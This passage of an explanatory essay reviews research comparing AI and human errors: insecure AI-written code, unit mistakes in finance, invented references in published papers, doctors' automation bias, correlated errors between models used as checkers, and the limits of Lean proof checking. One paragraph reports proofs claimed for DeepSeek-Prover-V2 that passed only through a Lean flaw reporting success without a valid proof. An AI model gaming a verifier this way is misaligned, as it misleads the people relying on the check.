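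The security results were still worse. The software found a weakness in 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clearest in Python, where it found weaknesses in 28% of Claude's functions and 15.5% of the human ones, and severe weaknesses in 7.5% and 1.5%. The choice of tasks may have put Claude at a disadvantage, since other models had already failed on them and Claude may share some of those models' habits. Results from these 600 tasks therefore don't establish how Claude does on ordinary ones.

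Static analysis doesn't test whether a function does what its description specifies. A function that adds sales tax twice may be tidy and secure and raise no warning. The study therefore leaves out the kind of error most relevant to automation, in which code correctly calculates the wrong thing.

### Code in working projects

Programmers usually test and edit a model's code before keeping it, so the code in real projects may have different faults from the model's unedited output. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for files in which a comment credits an AI tool for *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They compared the AI-written parts with code of similar length from the same project and in the same programming language, written before the project's first known use of AI.

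| Warnings per 1,000 lines | Human code | AI code |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.56 | 10.04 |
| High-risk | 0.52 | 0.514 |
| High-risk as a share of all | 3.8% | 5.1% |

The AI code had about a quarter fewer warnings overall but the same rate of high-risk ones, so high-risk warnings made up a larger share of the total. The same thing happened in the invented office, where the number of tenfold errors stayed at five.

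The results for individual languages conflict. In the real projects, AI code had more high-risk warnings than human code in C and fewer in Python and Java, but Improta and colleagues found the reverse in their experiment. The two teams used different analysis software, and Mao and colleagues studied code that somebody had chosen to keep. A check of 100 functions that Mao and colleagues' method had classed as AI-written confirmed only 87.

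AI and human code are also hard to compare because people give AI particular kinds of work. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that AI code is concentrated in tests, documentation and the routine code that connects other parts, while people still write most of the core logic and the settings that matter for security. Matching code by project and length only partly corrects for this. If models get the easier work, a lower rate of warnings doesn't show that they would do better than people on the harder parts.

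Studies that follow code after its release mostly find no sign that AI changes cause more bugs. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) examined three coding agents, which are AI tools that can change a program themselves. When a person fixed a bug, the researchers checked who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change a third as often as its share of all changes would predict, OpenHands 0.38 times as often, and Aider 0.56 times as often.

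That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measure counts only bugs that people fixed and misses any that developers asked the agent to repair. The results for reversals of earlier changes are more mixed. Developers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's changes, compared with 1.6% of people's in the same projects, but they undid 1.38% of OpenHands' changes, compared with 1.03% of people's.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' contributions led to later bugs slightly less often than people's, though most of the differences could be due to chance.

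Other measures favour human code. Mao and colleagues found that AI code needed more follow-up changes over the next 30 and 90 days, although not in the first week. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 contributions by agents with 6,618 by people. Names that agents introduced, such as function names, lasted a median of 3 days before someone removed them, compared with 34 days for names that people introduced. Early removal could mean that the code was bad or, in the paper's interpretation, only that agents get small, temporary jobs.

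*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) sorted the problems that AI tools introduced into real projects. About 89% were "code smells", signs of poor structure that don't by themselves make a program go wrong, while 6% affected correctness and 4.7% security. So models still make many minor errors in code, though they make few in spelling. A program can run with an unused variable, and the human code that models learn from contains many of them. Mao and colleagues found that unused or ineffective code was the most common problem for both people and AI.

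For code, real projects give the claim about share some support, since high-risk warnings made up slightly more of the total. The claim about frequency holds for security weaknesses in Python when a model, even Claude Opus 4.8, works from a short description, but not for the code that developers keep.

### Numbers and units

A language model writes the digits of an answer the same way it writes words, unless it passes the calculation to other software. Small models therefore make arithmetic mistakes that a pocket calculator never would. These mistakes have become rarer. On *FIND* (2026), a set of financial questions in Indian languages, models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) often chose a sound method but got the arithmetic wrong. Models with 27 to 32 billion parameters no longer made this kind of mistake.

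*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar change on questions from the three levels of the CFA exam for investment analysts. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini made fewer calculation errors than the older GPT-4o. Gaps in knowledge caused 40% of o1's mistakes at Level I, 79% at Level II and 70% at Level III. This resembles the pattern at the Zurich hospital, where dosing errors became a larger share of the total mainly because other errors fell.

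*FinChain* (2025), which tests models on multi-step financial problems, reports that the stronger ones still failed mainly through wrong arithmetic or wrongly applied formulas. Long chains of steps may bring back mistakes that models no longer make on short questions. Across six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek v3.2, 3 to 12 of 200 answers had an error of unit or precision. Some of these errors were tiny. For example, GPT-5-mini rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 and gave a rebate of $355.25, about a dollar too little.

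*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) gives an example of a much larger error. The task was to take figures from a company's accounts and state them in units of 10,000 yuan. A small model, which the example doesn't name, made all three figures about ten times too small:

| Figure for 2022, in units of 10,000 yuan | Correct | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Working capital | −19,368.16 | −1,936.82 |
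| Retained earnings | 75,991.92 | 7,599.19 |
| Total invested capital | 274,889.00 | 27,494.20 |

The model also labelled its figures "in units of 10,000", which makes the incorrect conversion look correct. The digits in the last row are also slightly wrong.

The paper describes another kind of error in large models, such as mishandling running totals. If a company's reports show sales of 90 for the first half of the year and 140 for the first nine months, sales in the third quarter were 50. A model that answers 140 has copied a reported figure correctly, but that figure covers all nine months. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either kind of error happens.

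Many financial tables state the unit only once, in the heading, where it is easy to miss. Suppose a table headed "in thousands of dollars" gives a company's revenue as 48,250 and its profit as 4,825, and the company has 193 employees. The table below shows what happens if a model reads the unit correctly, ignores the heading or reads the figures as millions.

| Unit assumed | Revenue | Revenue per employee | Profit as a share of revenue |
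|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands (correct) | $48.25 million | $250,000 | 10% |
| Single dollars | $48,250 | $250 | 10% |
| Millions | $48.25 billion | $250 million | 10% |

The last column is always right, because dividing one figure from the table by another cancels the unit. A reader who checks the profit margin will find it correct and may trust the rest. Calculating revenue per employee reveals the error, because the number of employees is not in thousands. A reader can't detect the error from the wording, because "revenue of $48.25 million" and "revenue of $48.25 billion" are equally natural.

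A model can avoid arithmetic slips by leaving the division to a calculator tool. But it still has to choose the numbers and their units, and the tool would return $250 as reliably as $250,000. Similarly, the nurse in Alberta had a working calculator but left out a division.

The CFA results support the claim about share, at least for knowledge gaps, but *FinChain* is evidence against it. None of these comparisons shows that models confuse units more often than people, who also make this mistake, as in the Bithumb case. All the results come from finance, so they are a poor guide to how well a model would calculate a drug dose.

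### References to papers that do not exist

A person copying a reference may misspell an author's name or get the year wrong, but is very unlikely to invent a whole article by accident. A language model can easily do this because references have a regular form, so it can combine a likely author, a likely title and a real journal into a reference to an article that does not exist.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference on machine learning. The references appeared in at least 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, and each had passed three to five expert reviewers.

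Two much larger counts appeared in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) sets them side by side. The first, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. That is only about one in 31,000 references, but the share of papers affected rose quickly:

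| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The second count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online archives. It estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025, and calls this figure conservative.

From about the same number of papers, the second study gets 36 times as many invented references for one year as the first found in just over three. Part of the gap may arise because the second study includes many papers that have not been peer reviewed. The first figure is also a count of references identified as invented, while the second is an estimate. Both studies found a steep rise, but the actual level remains very uncertain.

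Manual checks show why it is hard to measure how common invented references are. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education research. A cautious manual check found that only 30 of them, in 14 papers, were clearly invented. The SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the only conference with complete figures for both 2025 and 2026, went from 3 invented references to 17. Those 17 came from only seven papers, so a few careless authors can greatly change the count.

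Rare facts only partly explain these errors. An earlier theoretical paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argues that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because publications tend to appear more than once in the training text, or to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. Both kinds of error happen anyway, so they must have other causes, such as a model that has learned the pattern badly or tests that reward guessing.

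The theory better explains which parts of a reference models get wrong. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a study in which Rao and Callison-Burch tested how accurately models write each part of the references for 931 papers. The models did worst on the DOI, the string of characters that identifies a publication online. A paper's subject can suggest who wrote it and where it appeared, but not its DOI, which is arbitrary.

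A real reference can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. *MuninAI* mentions another project, by Li and colleagues, that distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. The large counts cover only whether sources exist, so they would miss a real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain, much as a check of an order's form would miss a valid order for the wrong drug. People also miscite papers in this way, and these counts can't show whether models do it more often.

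Of the four kinds of work, this one best supports the claim about frequency. Papers with an invented reference became about ten times as common between 2023 and early 2026, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a sharp rise after language models came into wide use. The counts measure how common these errors are in published papers, not how often a model invents a reference when asked for one. They also leave out ordinary slips such as wrong years, so they don't show whether invented references are a larger share of all mistakes in references.

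*LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that the invented references disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent. Like the errors caused by the wrong exchange rate in the spreadsheet, these errors lean the same way, so they don't cancel out and they distort any count of who gets cited.

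## Whether people catch these errors, and where the comparison fails

Several expert reviewers missed each of the invented references in the NeurIPS papers. One explanation is that reviewers used to treat bad spelling and clumsy sentences as warning signs, and models now produce few of them.

### An argument from lost surface errors

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Generative models remove surface errors, such as misspellings and ungrammatical sentences.
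2. When people write without a model, surface errors and errors of content tend to occur in the same documents, because carelessness causes both.
3. Reviewers use surface errors to decide which documents to read closely.
4. Therefore reviewers now miss more errors of content.

Suppose a reviewer gets 100 reports and has time to read 30 closely. Fourteen reports contain a wrong figure, and ten of those are among the 30 reports with the worst spelling. By reading those 30, the reviewer finds ten wrong figures and misses four. Then the authors start using a model that corrects their language but not their figures. The reviewer can no longer use spelling to choose what to read, so he or she picks 30 reports at random, finds about four wrong figures and misses about ten. That is more than twice as many missed as before, even though the reports contain the same number of wrong figures.

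How much the reviewer loses depends on how well spelling predicted wrong figures. If the 30 worst-spelled reports had contained only four of the 14 wrong figures, as a random 30 would, the reviewer would lose nothing. The model could also make up for the loss by cutting the number of wrong figures to five or fewer.

The evidence on spelling and translation supports the first premise, but models still leave unused parameters in code, and their mathematical writing can be poor. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

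His remark also slightly supports the third premise, because it describes an expert who would use the quality of the writing to decide what to read. That could have misled him, though, since a badly written proof can be correct. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable.

Testing the second premise would require counting both kinds of error in the same documents. The earlier comparisons of prescriptions and student essays total each kind across a whole sample, so they don't show whether a badly written prescription was more likely to contain a wrong dose. Bad grammar may also mean only that an author is writing in a second language. A reviewer who took it for carelessness would read the wrong papers closely and would do better ignoring the grammar.

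*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses the related idea that fluent, confident language makes people trust a model too much. It calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. A direct test would give reviewers the same wrong content in polished and in clumsy wording. The experiments with doctors described below compare right advice with wrong advice, or work done with and without advice, so they show how often people miss a model's errors but not whether good writing is the reason.

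### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

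| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 and 18.3 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the model, but about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

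The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. If doctors working alone would have got 76% of the diagnoses right, the partly wrong advice did not lower accuracy.

People also follow wrong advice that contains no persuasive prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating next to each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The suggestion was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

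| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias can be strong even when the machine gives only a rating on a scale, which has no style to impress anyone. Fluent language may add to the bias. This probably happens less often in practice than in the experiment, because few clinics would keep using a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 images.

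Showing people how a model reached its answer doesn't seem to help much. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had seen a biased answer from a model often kept their own diagnosis or switched to a worse one, and seeing the model's reasoning made no clear difference. This is weak evidence of harm, since a doctor who kept the same diagnosis may have been right to ignore the model. The doctors also tended to rate the biased answers less favourably, so they may have noticed that something was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using models for second opinions, cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the effect of biased advice.

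A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 trained doctors, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light. The researchers derived these ratings from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than a model's own errors, which they might share.

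### More errors corrected than introduced

AI help can reduce the total number of errors even if it sometimes misleads people. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that looks up and cites medical texts. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

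Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows where the change came from. Some of its counts are the totals minus the reported numbers.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

The doctors made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA, or 40% fewer. With CORA, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them when CORA was wrong. Total harm would rise only if each new error did, on average, almost five times as much damage as each correction prevented. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice, since no group got a second try without CORA.

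By these counts, CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. *AI Consilium* describes randomized trials in which adding a doctor to a model also didn't automatically improve results. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion.

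Chanda and colleagues also examined which signals doctors relied on. Citations were usually a good signal. When most raters thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they saw no support. But citations also misled doctors when CORA was wrong. Doctors who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it.

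As in the argument about surface errors, people may have relied on a signal that is usually right and been misled when it was wrong. But the study doesn't prove that the citations caused the change. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the cited text.

### How a model differs from a calculator

The doctors who used CORA entered nothing wrong, and about one answer in eight was still false. A working calculator doesn't give false answers to correct entries, so its user has to check only the entry and the choice of calculation. The user of a model also has to check the answer.

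A model can also turn a wrong request into a right result, which is harder to imagine with a calculator. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more, and asked it to write the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof.

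The flawed proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT used the correct one, and Lean accepted its proof. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the code could easily conclude that the original argument was sound. Somebody who typed the wrong factors into a calculator with *x* = 0 would have got −1 instead of 1, and might have noticed that the result should not be negative.

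Unlike a calculator, a model may also answer the same question differently each time, and this can expose an error even to somebody who doesn't know the right answer. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, at least two of them had to be wrong.

Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. A model that guesses at random among 365 dates will repeat itself about once in 365 times, so two matching answers suggest that it isn't just guessing. But a model that has learned a common misconception, or that misreads a table's heading the same way every time, will repeat its mistake. Suppose ten answers in 100 are wrong, five from random guesses and five from repeated mistakes. A second run will expose nearly all the guesses but none of the repeated mistakes. It will also flag some correct answers, when the model is right the first time and wrong the second.

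A model can also do some of the checks that people stopped doing when they gave up slide rules. Someone who asks for a caffeine dose can ask the model to estimate the result first, check the units or convert the dose into tablets. The model might also flag an implausible dose without being asked, because users often mention what a number is for. The phone in the caffeine experiment received only 76.6 and 0.4, so nothing in the entry showed that the result was a dose for one person.

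The value of such a check depends on whether it is independent. If a model has misread a table in thousands as one in millions, its estimate will probably start from the same error and confirm the wrong result. The user then has false confirmation, as with the label on the fluorouracil bag.

### A second model as checker

A user could ask a different model instead, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

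| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs with the same basic design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A more accurate checker may therefore be less independent of the model it checks.

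Kim and colleagues had one model grade another, counting an answer as right if the grader would have given the same one. The grader therefore accepted every error the two models shared and rejected right answers to questions it got wrong itself. As a result, it overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones.

A second model fails to expose an error only when it gets the same question wrong and picks the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they choose at random among three wrong options, the second will repeat about 3% of the first one's errors. Suppose instead that the second gets half of the questions the first got wrong wrong too, and picks the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It will then repeat 30% of the first one's errors, nine times as many, but it is still worth consulting because it exposes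 the other 70%.

Using more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

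At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, though. So some model had the right answer in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. A lawyer could treat disagreement as a reason to look up the law. But with 15 models, at least one may dissent on most questions, including many that the majority gets right, and the lawyer would then have as much to look up as before.

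Averaging forecasts has the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula given earlier for averaging correlated errors, averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces the typical error by 32%, while averaging the three models' forecasts reduces it by only 8%.

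A calculation tool is free of a language model's misconceptions, but it handles only the arithmetic. Proof checkers such as Lean check a whole argument with the same kind of reliability.

### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

A Lean user writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if it establishes the theorem as written, regardless of how well the argument reads.

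OpenAI released many of its October manuscripts with Lean proofs. The 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. OpenAI acknowledged that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

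Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. People make small slips like this in algebra by hand, and this one spread to the dependent papers much as a wrong formula spreads through a spreadsheet. If the proof had been written faithfully in Lean, the kernel should have rejected the invalid step.

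OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, for reasons that included faulty proofs and incorrect claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The revisions and the three withdrawals make up about 2% of the collection. This figure doesn't estimate the error rate, because few people had had time to read the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about earlier attempts at ten research problems, that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

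The manuscripts with Lean proofs need expert review too, because the kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem means what the mathematician meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains how the two can differ. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a number divided by zero is also 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can prove a different theorem from the one intended. A formal theorem can also start from assumptions that contradict each other. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the kernel will accept a proof of such a theorem, even though the theorem applies to nothing.

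Translating a theorem into Lean is like typing numbers into a calculator. If the translation is wrong, Lean's kernel can correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem, just as calculators have always given correct answers to mistyped sums.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The software raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 of them pointed to real faults, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false. The warnings include false alarms, and some problems appear in several variants, so these counts don't give an error rate. The researchers also found that in older versions of Lean, one command could report success without a valid proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for writing proofs, relied on this flaw, which Lean's developers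 have since fixed.

The evidence on how often models mistranslate theorems is mixed. For *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a researcher checked seven formal versions that a model had successfully produced against the original statements and found three unfaithful. One of them expressed only one direction of an equivalence between two conditions. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating whole textbooks, reports that a human expert checked every theorem used in its tests and found none that needed changing. The paper used human review because models that review translations "can share correlated failure modes".

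Automatic methods catch some mistranslations. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compared several on a test set with known mistranslations. Checking only that the Lean statement was properly formed caught 41.2% of them, and asking a language model to judge caught 63.3%. The paper's own method, which compares what follows from the statement with what should follow from the original, caught 89.6% and wrongly rejected 3% of the faithful translations. The method was presented at a workshop and has not yet been shown to work elsewhere.

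Even a faithful translation of the theorem doesn't show that the proof people read is correct. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and published a written proof with a Lean version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

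Bastounis and colleagues found that the written proof and the Lean version don't match. One step in the written proof limits the size of a function's derivatives (its rates of change) up to order *m*, using the derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The closest step in the Lean version uses derivatives up to order *m* + 5. The Lean step assumes more to reach the same conclusion, so it is a weaker result, and the kernel's acceptance of it doesn't confirm the written step.

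They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. In the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided an expert has checked the final statement in Lean. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use a step from the written paper, because Lean's kernel never checked that step.

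Bastounis and colleagues also argue that removing every ambiguity from mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, but an expert can often check a particular theorem of only a few lines. Models can also help. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to compare the written step with the Lean code, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes. They had told it which step to look at, though, so this doesn't show that it would have found the mismatch in the whole proof.
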